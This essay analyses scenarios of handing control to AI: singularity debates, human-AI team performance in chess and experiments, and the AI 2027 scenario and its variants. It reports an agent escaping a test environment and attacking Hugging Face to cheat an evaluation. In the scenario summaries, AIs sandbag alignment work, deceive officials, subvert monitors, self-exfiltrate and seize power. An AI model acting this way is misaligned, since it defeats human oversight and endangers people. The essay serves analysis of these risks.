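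Altman ended his essay with the hope that the world would scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". But in July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that Altman said in a podcast released days later, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed, saying that the models had been pursuing a task people gave them, had not set their own goals and could not sustain themselves, and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

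The disagreement is partly about what "singularity" means. Kurzweil's singularity is an unmistakable break, so we can say that it hasn't happened yet. Altman's singularity begins while people are still in control and life seems normal, and Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that each new capability can then count as another sign of it. It is hard to think of an observation that would show it had not begun.

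### Mowshowitz on adaptation and the two-step plan

Altman's essay reassures readers that in the 2030s people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who goes through the essay almost line by line in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, replies that people did all that in 1000 BC too, so this promises little more than that people will still be alive.

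Mowshowitz mainly objects to Altman's faith that people will adapt. Altman points to the new jobs that followed the industrial revolution. Mowshowitz answers that people adapted to earlier machines by using them as tools, while remaining the most capable agents. If AI does everything better, it will do the new jobs better too, except those that count only when a person does them. This seems right about paid work if Altman's forecasts come true, but people could still have worthwhile things to do. Altman says we are hard-wired to care about other people and not much about machines, which could keep a fair number of activities human.

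Altman's plan for safety has two steps. Developers should first solve alignment, so that AI reliably pursues what people "collectively really want over the long-term". They should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without concentrating it in any person, company or country, and give users a lot of freedom within broad bounds that society sets. Mowshowitz thinks the two steps conflict. For example, a user might ask for help designing an app that will keep teenagers scrolling all night. If the AI refuses because this isn't what people collectively want, the user doesn't have much freedom, but if it helps, it isn't aligned in Altman's sense.

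The broad bounds are supposed to settle such cases, but Altman leaves defining them to a future public conversation. Mowshowitz doubts that society can hold that conversation well, and sees no reason to expect that whoever has power will share it voluntarily. He concedes that very rich societies would probably treat poor people fairly well even if nothing forced them to, and that there is a good argument for not setting policy before the wealth exists. That argument works for tax rates but is much weaker for deciding who controls superintelligence, because people who waited might no longer be able to decide.

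### Teslo on self-determination

The writer Ruxandra Teslo argues that people would lose something important even if everything went as the optimists hope, with a kind AI and nobody going hungry. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), she describes an engineer at a large AI company who calmly expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this future, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo calls this vision "handover". People would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer directed. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or at what point most of humanity would have agreed to it.

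EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) reports two more of her arguments. A permanent transfer of authority could keep later generations from making their own choices. And once people had given up oversight, they could not know whether the AI was still using its power in their interest. The second argument troubles even someone who cares only about welfare, because people could not tell a benevolent ruler from one that had begun to drift.

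Her objection is mostly about collective choice. Graylin and Altman both leave individuals a good deal of freedom, since Graylin's citizens choose how to contribute to society and Altman's can refuse to "plug in" to a computer. Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* traces the word "autonomy" to a city's ability to give itself its own laws. People under Graylin's superintelligence could lack that kind of autonomy, with no say in the law, even if they were free to paint all day.

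It is unclear how many AI developers want a handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports it, and a larger share within the companies. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published the essay, so her estimate is an impression, not a survey result. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, denies that he or his company wants a handover, and senior researchers at rival companies have also rejected it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, believes that most of the leaders dislike the idea but have no better plan. The only less bad alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

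The optimists' best reply is that people can delegate power and still govern themselves, as long as they can take it back. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates, and voters don't usually feel they have lost control of their country. Graylin's oracle fits this model easily, and an AI administration could too, if it held office for a fixed term and voters could dismiss it. Optimists can also say that human rule doesn't guarantee later generations much of a choice. An essay from the research organisation Forethought warns that AI could lock in the moral beliefs of people alive today, and argues that if we do hand over control, it should be to AIs that reflect on ethics and change their minds. Graylin makes a similar point when he notes that people once found slavery acceptable.

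Forethought's argument is about reaching the right answers. That doesn't really address Teslo's objection, because a colony is still a colony even if its governors are wise. The argument from delegation does address it, but only while people can run things themselves. A reader commenting on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* warns that institutions can formally survive but lose the competence to take back control, like the tax office that closed its assessors' unit. Graylin's last phase includes neither a vote to dismiss the AI nor people trained to replace it.

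## Human, mixed and AI periods: transitions that differ from field to field

The idea that people and computers will be partners until computers can manage alone is much older than Graylin's or Altman's timetables. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) compared the partnership to a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other to survive. In 1957 he had tracked his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, for example by plotting graphs or converting other people's measurements. He thought computers could do that work while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results.

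Licklider was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years" of their partnership with computers. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left 15 years to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". That range is too wide to be much of a forecast. His more useful claim is that there will be a fairly long interim in which people and computers together make the main intellectual advances.

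### Three periods in each field

The AI researchers Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar apply a similar idea to each field of activity separately, defining periods by who performs best rather than who makes the decisions. In a field's human period, people clearly outperform AI, though AI may help a little. In the mixed period, which they call a "cyborg period", people and AI have different strengths, and a team of both beats either alone. In the AI period, people add almost nothing or make the results worse. Each field therefore has two transitions, and different fields can go through them decades apart. When they wrote, Kulveit and Hadshar put chess in its AI period, programming and financial trading arguably in their mixed periods, and long-term planning jobs such as running a company in the human period. They said some fields might never reach an AI period and others might skip the mixed one.

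Kulveit and Hadshar think the order of the transitions matters a great deal. Suppose AI becomes very good at coordination, such as negotiating agreements and checking that everyone keeps them, before it can do AI research. Governments could use fairly limited systems to bargain over the limits on more powerful ones, and a large enough coalition might be able to enforce the result. If AI research comes first, AI could improve quickly (the scenario *AI 2027* has this happening within about three years) while diplomats still negotiated at human speed. The limits they agreed on might then apply to systems that were no longer in use.

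Coordination first is probably the safer order, but a system that helps governments reach agreements could also help companies lobby against them. Kulveit and Hadshar doubt that anyone can predict the order, so they recommend getting good at changing course. They expect many of the key decisions about deploying AI to fall in the mixed periods, when teams of humans and AI have more power than people ever had alone and there is still time to change direction. It would therefore help to know how long a mixed period lasts, and chess has the best records.

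### How long people helped chess computers

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a chess program, or engine, during the game. The engine would calculate while the person supplied the strategy. Freestyle tournaments later let people and machines enter in any combination.

The most famous of these took place online in 2005. The entrants included grandmasters with several computers each, and two versions of the chess supercomputer Hydra. Hydra also played Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, that June, winning five games and drawing one (*The Year 2005 in Review*). Yet neither version got past the main tournament (ChessBase, *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*). Two amateurs with three computers, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the event,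 beating teams of strong grandmasters (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005). Their ratings were 1685 and 1398, whereas a grandmaster's is usually around 2500. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov concluded that teams had dominated even the strongest computers, and he thought that managing several engines well could make up for being weaker at chess.

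The amateurs' win was part of a longer run of success for teams. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that a team consistently took first place in the eight big freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. But their moves were not better than the engines' on every measure. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Ken Regan used a later engine to grade 850 freestyle performances from those events and about as many by engines alone. When he ranked them by how often a move matched the later engine's choice, teams had eight of the best ten performances and 85 of the best hundred. When he ranked them by the average size of the errors, teams had slightly under half of the best hundred.

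By 2014 human-computer teams had only a small lead over unassisted engines. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reported that the teams were ahead 53.5 to 42.5 after 18 of 29 rounds, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. The teams had White, which is an advantage, in 54 of the 96 games. Weighting the two colours equally reduces their share of the points from about 56% to 54%. Twenty of their 24 wins came with White, and Nickel thought their edge almost vanished if they got nothing from the opening. People also needed time to contribute. At the second freestyle event, where games were short, an unassisted engine had come third, and Nickel reported that the organisers planned longer games so that people could play "a more constructive role".

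Correspondence chess allows engines and gives people far more time, because a game can last for months or years. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* how he beat the Russian champion in a 2017 event with a move that people and engines had both missed. He says engines based on neural networks have since made such wins very rare. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he partly attributes a win over the Russian champion in the same event to Russian players' lack of powerful computers, so human insight may not fully explain the result. *Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023) counts only three decisive games among 119 genuine results in the final that Edwards won, and one-move blunders decided two of those.

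The next final had 126 draws and 10 wins. All ten wins were against Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion who died during the event, and the ten winners now share the title, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025). The 34th final was 54% complete in August 2026, and Tani (2026), in a report of the same title, says every finished game was a draw.

The finals show that the best players can hardly ever turn their own ideas into wins. The draws alone don't prove that people have become useless, because if perfect play leads to a draw, neither a person nor a faster computer can do better against a good enough opponent. Still, human help at the top level seems to have stopped mattering somewhere between 2014 and the early 2020s, roughly twenty years after Kasparov's experiment and even longer after his defeat. If other fields are similar, we can learn little about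 when people will stop being useful from the date a machine first beats the best person.

Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated what happens to a human-engine chess team as the engine becomes stronger. They paired Maia, a program that imitates human players, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. When the two chose different moves, a "manager" program picked one. With partners of similar strength, Maia alone scored 40% of the available points against a common opponent, Leela alone 35%, and the team 54% under the best realistic manager. As the researchers substituted stronger versions of Leela, the team's advantage shrank and then disappeared. But an idealised manager that could simulate how each game would continue still gained from Maia's suggestions, so the difficulty was recognising when to use them.

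Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) argue in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* that when an engine is far stronger than a person, the person has few chances to improve its choice and many to make it worse. They add that useful human work can shift to other tasks. Once players had strong engines, traditional chess skill predicted results less well, and skill in choosing and configuring engines began to matter. This work may not stay human either.

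### Experiments on teams outside chess

Ciancarini and Pareschi separate the question of whether an AI helps a person from the question of whether the two should work as a team. If *P* is performance, *H* a person and *A* an AI system, the AI helps the person when *P*(*H* + *A*) is greater than *P*(*H*). The team is worth keeping on performance grounds only when *P*(*H* + *A*) is greater than both *P*(*H*) and *P*(*A*), a condition that a field in its mixed period has to meet.

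In experiments, teams of people and AI do better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two does better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, teams scored 0.64 above people alone and 0.23 below the better of the two. They scored 0.46 above people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 below the AI alone when the AI was better.

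One research group in the pool used the same design on different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. In sorting photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people working with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people working with the AI 69%, which made them less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

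The hotel reviews show how much this judgement matters. If the errors were independent, the person and the AI would disagree on 48% of the reviews, and the AI would be right in 69% of those cases. The team's accuracy would fall to 69%, the figure in the experiment, if the person overruled the AI at random in about a fifth of the disagreements, and would rise to 88% if the person always knew which of them was right.

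Most of the pooled experiments predate today's AI, so they are now mainly of historical interest. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, which writes text or makes images, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 results, from 54 experiments, also included the AI working alone, and in those the teams fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The studies are almost all different and the margins of error overlap, so these results don't show that teams have got worse since 2024. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work themselves, and because they accepted only peer-reviewed papers, many of the systems studied are probably well behind the best ones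 now.

Trials with doctors fit the same pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a 2024 trial in which doctors using the AI model GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials. In the 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care than doctors without it, but took longer. In the 2026 trial, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors using AI did not clearly beat AI alone in either trial. On this evidence, some kinds of diagnosis may already be leaving the mixed period, though diagnosis is only part of a doctor's job.

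Averaging human and AI judgements doesn't always help. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no gain from combining the best human forecaster of business ventures with the best AI model, though the people and models never worked together while forecasting. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) shows mathematically how this can happen, because no gain is possible once the correlation between the partners' errors passes a certain threshold. An AI trained on human judgements could easily make the same mistakes as people.

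Some of the losses may be fixable. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the division of labour may not be the cause. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 2024 data and found better prospects for teams when people both received explanations from the AI and learned how their decisions had turned out. Creative work was also more promising. In the 2024 analysis, teams that created content such as text or images beat the better partner by 0.19, though that could have been chance.

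### Ten fields, as an illustration

An invented example shows how separate transitions add up. Suppose a society has ten fields, and each hands its decisions to AI as soon as AI capability reaches that field's threshold. Capability starts at zero and rises by one unit a year. If the thresholds are 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 30, one field hands over every three years and the whole transition takes 30 years. If they are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and so on up to 3, the transition takes three years.

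The thresholds could also be close together but much further away, between 27 and 30. Then no field would hand over to AI for 27 years, and all ten would do so within the next three. People in year 26 would have little reason to think a transition was coming, even though AI had been improving steadily.

Now suppose each handover makes capability rise faster, perhaps because AI in one field produces better tools for the rest.

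| Increase in the rate of progress after each handover | Thresholds spread over 30 units | Thresholds within 3 units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 years | 3 years |
| 20% | 15 years | 18 months |
| 100% | 6 years | 7 months |

With a 20% increase and widely spread thresholds, the first five handovers take almost eleven years and the last five take a little over four. With a 100% increase, the first still takes three years, but the last three come within a week of one another. Institutions that judged their preparation time from the early handovers would badly overestimate how long they had before the late ones.

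The order of the fields also matters, because they probably don't all speed up progress equally. Suppose only AI research speeds it up, and doubles the rate. The transition then takes 16.5 years if AI research is the first of the widely spread fields to hand over to AI, and 30 years if it is the last. If coordination came first and AI research last, society would have 27 years to use its better tools for reaching agreements. In the opposite order, it would get those tools only after the other nine fields had handed over.

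The example is too simple because real institutions choose whether to hand decisions over to AI. A threshold therefore depends partly on policy, and a government can raise it by requiring that people decide.

### Could the partnership last?

Some people argue that the mixed period need not end, and that a lasting partnership is the only stable arrangement in which people still matter. On this view, companies that use a very capable AI only as a tool or adviser will lose to competitors that give theirs more freedom. They also expect open conflict between people and AI to end with one side in control, and a ruling AI to eventually have no reason to keep people involved. A partnership avoids these problems if neither side can do without the other. Their favourite comparison is with mitochondria, which began as free-living bacteria and became a permanent part of our cells.

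But a cell can't survive without its mitochondria, whereas chess engines needed people only for a while. The experiments suggest that the same can happen wherever AI becomes better at the task. Supporters of the partnership argument also accept that rule by AI might be stable in itself. They exclude it because it would leave people without a meaningful role, which is a good reason to want a partnership but not a reason to expect one.

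The more persuasive proposals would deliberately make AI depend on people. Laws could require several human-supervised systems to approve any large payment or use of weapons, and developers could train AI so that it cannot improve without regular feedback from many people. Such a partnership could outlast the mixed period because it wouldn't require people to be better than AI at anything. But the rules could be repealed, and a country that dropped them might gain an advantage if its AI worked better without people. Chess gives some reason to hope that such rules could last. Ordinary tournaments ban engines, and players keep to the ban even though engines would play better, because they care about who wins and not just about the quality of the moves. Citizens might support limits on AI for a similar reason, if they care about who governs them as well as how well they are governed.

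### Is government like chess?

Chess has fixed rules and an agreed result, so an engine can play itself millions of times and learn from every game. Governments have no agreed measure of success, and they can't rerun a decade with a different pension policy. These differences should make it harder for AI to overtake people at governing. There may be no AI period at all for questions such as how much inequality to accept, where being better than people has no clear meaning. Other parts of government are much more like chess because officials can check the results, such as whether software finds errors in tax returns or sends ambulances by the quickest route.

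Without a score, it is also harder to know when a mixed period has ended. Chess players could enter an engine without a human partner and count its points. Almost nobody can run that test on a finance ministry, so one government might keep officials who only make its decisions worse, and another might dismiss officials who were still catching serious mistakes. Even in research on human-AI teams, where the comparison is easy, most experiments with generative AI never tested the AI alone.

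Chess also makes the loss of human influence look more harmless than it would be in government. A correspondence player still submits every move and receives the title, so formal authority has hardly changed, although engines do most of the analysis. A player who stops trusting the engines risks only a lost game, and anyone who prefers human chess can play that instead, but citizens can't leave their government so easily.

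## AI 2027: a handover within about three years

AI research differs from other fields because getting better at it could help AI overtake people sooner in the rest. The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for this in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine "could design even better machines" (quoted in Lermen, 2026, *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*). He expected an intelligence explosion to follow and leave people far behind.

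Sixty years later, the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how such an explosion might lead to AI-led management and then to human extinction, all within about three years.

### Where Good's argument can fail

Lermen writes the argument as d*C*/d*t* = *kC*, where *C* is how good AI is at AI research and *k* is a constant. The rate of improvement is proportional to *C*, so *C* doubles at regular intervals. With diminishing returns, this proportionality would no longer hold, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first and each further gain takes more work.

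Replacing *C* on the right-hand side with *C*^*p* allows for this. Each doubling then takes 2^(1 − *p*) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes a year. If *p* is 0.5, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last, and the tenth takes almost 23 years. If *p* is 1.5, each takes about 29% less time, and capability would grow without limit during the fourth year if nothing else constrained it. Good's argument shows that the feedback exists, but it gives no reason to expect one value of *p* over another.

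Slow experiments and limited computing power could also hold research back. Suppose a project needs ten days of thinking and programming and then ten days to train a test model. An AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would only halve the total time. A thousand such AIs would have to share the same chips. Lermen also names finite data and hardware supply as possible bottlenecks.

*AI 2027* allows for these limits. At one point its fictional company has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working 30 times as fast, but its search for better training methods goes only four times as fast. The scenario also accepts that ideas will run out. But if human researchers would have hit that limit in five to ten years, AI working 100 times as fast would hit it in 18 to 37 days. Such a ceiling limits how far an explosion goes without slowing it down. AI could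 run a government only if the ceiling is above the level of ability required, and nobody knows whether it is.

### From automated research to a 6–4 vote

AI 2027 has two endings. Its authors wrote the "race" ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. When they published the scenario in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to overtake people at everything, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought the events of that year could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster.

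The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates programming in March 2027. By June, it makes a year of progress in training methods every month. Most of its staff can no longer contribute, and some do harm by micromanaging, but research would still slow by half without any people. By September, 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 do a year's research every week. In Kulveit and Hadshar's terms, AI research has gone through its mixed period in months, whereas chess took roughly twenty years.

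OpenBrain's executives still have formal authority over the research, but Agent-4 mostly controls it in practice. People cannot read enough of its work to supervise it closely. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI researchers would produce about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, while 1,000 people reading full time would read about 100 million words. OpenBrain therefore relies on an older model to monitor Agent-4. It also puts Agent-4 in charge of the company's cybersecurity.

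Training has rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks, but for honesty only where somebody could check. It ends up with the goals of continuing its research and gaining influence, and it secretly plans to make the next model loyal to itself. The safety team notices that Agent-4 does some alignment work better when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with OpenBrain.

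The safety team wants to bring back the older model, but its evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. At this point the committee has both the formal authority and enough effective control to stop using it, since two changed votes would have reversed the decision.

### Advisers, robots and a treaty

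In November 2027 OpenBrain deploys Agent-5, which Agent-4 has designed to serve Agent-4. Within weeks, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult it, and almost all do so for hours every day. Agent-5 slants its advice and trades favours. Officials still make the decisions, but Agent-5 increasingly determines what they know. By the middle of 2028 it still needs permission for major decisions and almost always gets it. AI 2027 puts the last plausible chance for people to keep control in December 2027.

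AI 2027 does not assume that an AI could talk anybody into anything. According to AI 2027, the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is a modest assumption about persuasion, but ordinary lobbyists face rivals and journalists who can expose them. The scenario also makes the much larger assumption that Agent-5 has subverted the system meant to monitor it.

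Agent-5 then convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons and promises them a defence within months. The commanders put aside their discomfort about removing people from military decisions. China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Commanders on both sides keep the legal right to give orders, but the two AIs effectively control the arms race.

The build-up needs factories, so both governments create special economic zones, where they waive most regulations and let AI plan production. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Workers build the factories, following detailed instructions from Agent-5 on smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. Governments could legally close the zones, and investors own much of what is inside, but Agent-5 decides what to build. Most of this growth comes after people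 have lost control, and Kokotajlo had warned in 2020 that this might happen.

In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop the arms race. Their AIs propose that both be replaced by Consensus-1, a jointly designed successor whose goal would be for both countries to flourish. The governments have the formal authority to accept, and inspectors watch the Americans replace the old system on every chip. But the inspectors can't see the new system's goals, which are a compromise between those of the two AIs that built it. Afterwards, political leaders and managers do their jobs only as a formality, while most other people live on a very generous basic income.

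By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean, and Consensus-1 gets permission to expand into areas where people live. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors. People had kept formal authority until then, but they had lost control long before.

### Consent obtained by deception

In this story, people approve almost every transfer of power. The committee votes, officials ask for advice, commanders deploy the weapons systems, legislatures or ministries waive the rules, and governments sign the treaty. Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup at the end of 2027, but people might still be able to switch it off, so it works through existing institutions. The violence comes about two and a half years later, when the AI already holds power.

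The handover is only partly voluntary, since people agree to it because they are deceived, and Agent-5 may blackmail a few officials. The deception also makes the scenario relevant to more hopeful ones. For two years, life under Agent-5 and Consensus-1 looks much like Graylin's patron phase or Altman's gentle singularity, with cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. People in the story treat each week without a betrayal as further evidence that the AI is safe. This evidence is weak, because an AI that was waiting until it could not lose would behave just as well.

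The handover in AI 2027 counts as sudden because institutions have little time to respond. Only nine months pass between the automation of programming and the last plausible chance to keep control, and the government holds one serious vote in that time.

### Two other versions of the race

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. The government gives the company its rivals' computing power and brings in outside researchers, who return to a design that reasons in readable text so that they can catch misalignment as it appears. They eventually build a superintelligence that obeys a small group of OpenBrain executives and officials. This group uses its power mostly for good, but it is the only group of people still in control, and the public depends on its goodwill much as it depends on Agent-5's in the other ending. AI 2027 presents this ending as the most likely way for people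 to stay in charge from the same starting point, not as a recommendation.

Both endings of *AI 2027* give one company a clear lead. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead has three American companies within a month of one another. Executives who want to release new agents early for revenue and investment prevail over those who want more time to fix them. While updating a hospital network's software, one agent removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four patients die. Competition speeds up deployment, but it also gives the public an early warning that *AI 2027* lacked. Congress passes a long-delayed law, and the President later orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

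The order comes too late because Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and from there it spreads to computers around the world. In November 2027 it publishes itself on the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American dominance. The President has both formal authority and effective control over the copies in American data centres, but has neither over copies elsewhere. This spread comes close to physical irreversibility, and it doesn't require people to depend on the system.

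### Plan A's staged transfer

In July 2026, most of the same authors published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which recommends a strategy called Plan A. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, in a world where it would otherwise arrive in 2030.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who helped write both scenarios, explains the steps. In the late 2020s, the United States and China agree to find nearly all of the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. In the early 2030s, they let companies train more capable AI up to a shared limit, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s, they stop raising it at roughly the level of the best human experts. For about the next ten years, huge numbers of these systems work on alignment and other problems inside guarded data centres, while AI forecasters advise voters and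 politicians.

Around 2040, if everyone is very confident that the AI is aligned, governments hand over to it what the plan calls the sovereignty layer. This includes final control of nuclear weapons and of anything else people could use to destroy the arrangement. People keep the policy layer, which covers day-to-day decisions. A president could still change taxes, but if someone attempted a coup and tried to launch the missiles, the AI would refuse.

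Plan A is the slowest of these scenarios and the only one in which people knowingly give AI the last word. The plan has to lock in the transfer deliberately, making it very hard to reverse, because a president who could take back control of the missiles at will could also do so during a coup. People would keep effective control over ordinary policy only as long as the AI respected the limits of its authority, and somebody would have to decide whether a disputed order fell within them. If the AI decided, it could gain power without any further handover.

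The transition can also be too slow, because arms-control agreements often collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The planners expect inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing chips, and estimate that a country could use the hidden remainder to gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. The plan also assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, so it is uncertain whether anyone would begin the transition.

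### AI research at the end of 2026

Evidence from 2026 bears mainly on the first step of *AI 2027*, the automation of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated in November that its agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the results were uneven, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failing at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

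If a project had five tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, an agent would finish it about 2% of the time. Agents can retry, and people can correct them, so the figure is more useful for showing why people still matter than for predicting failure. According to an earlier OpenAI report of the same title, from September, people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

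Inventing something new is harder. The research group Epoch AI gave recent models a problem that a human team had solved with a method for training AI on its own past mistakes. The models had never seen this method. Their best attempt achieved 15% of its gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The test covered only one method, so it doesn't show how models would do across AI research as a whole. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap in ordinary work. None of the six models tested, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of capabilities, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

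AI that can't invent a training method may still help people find one sooner. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central conclusion.

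Together, these results put AI research in its mixed period. They also fairly closely match the scenario, in which OpenBrain keeps its researchers until mid-2027 because AI is slow to learn which ideas are worth pursuing.

The team behind the scenario thinks events are now ahead of it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario reaches five months later. Unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

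These forecasts have changed a lot. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Even in his version of the group's model, a 1.7-times speed-up by November had a probability below 4%. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and the new forecasts are mostly based on the first possibility. The new forecasts may be right, but a large part of the change rests on a single uncertain measurement.

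### Would institutions adopt AI that fast?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's effects on society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They accept that AI is transformative, that it will keep improving quickly and that it may automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and governing is largely open-ended.

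Evidence from programming gives their view some support. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study in which AI agents produced more code but teams did not ship more finished software, because people had to review it all. *AI 2027* includes some of this friction too. The Pentagon is slow to integrate AI in 2026, and even in 2028 new medicines go through the regulator at what the scenario calls an excruciatingly slow speed.

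The usual reply is that competition can force organisations to adopt AI before they are ready. Armies are under even more pressure than companies, because an army that involves people in every decision might lose to one that doesn't. The reply is weaker for a tax office or a benefits agency, which has no rival to take its work. Courts and voters can also punish a government that delegates badly.

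A better reply is that the handover in *AI 2027* needs very few adopters. The first is an AI company, which already uses its own models and needs nobody else's permission to use them for research, followed by a few hundred officials and commanders. Hospitals, schools and small firms could take decades to reorganise while the people at the top of government came to depend on an AI adviser within months. Slow adoption in most workplaces would then not protect the decisions that matter most. But the officials would still have to trust the adviser with those decisions, and the 2026 evidence about AI research doesn't show that they would.

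### Slowing down on purpose

Developers can also choose to go more slowly. Dario Amodei of Anthropic considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but thinks companies should slow down enough to be safe (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the company wanted to improve its security and alignment and was not responding to an incident (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026). He calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

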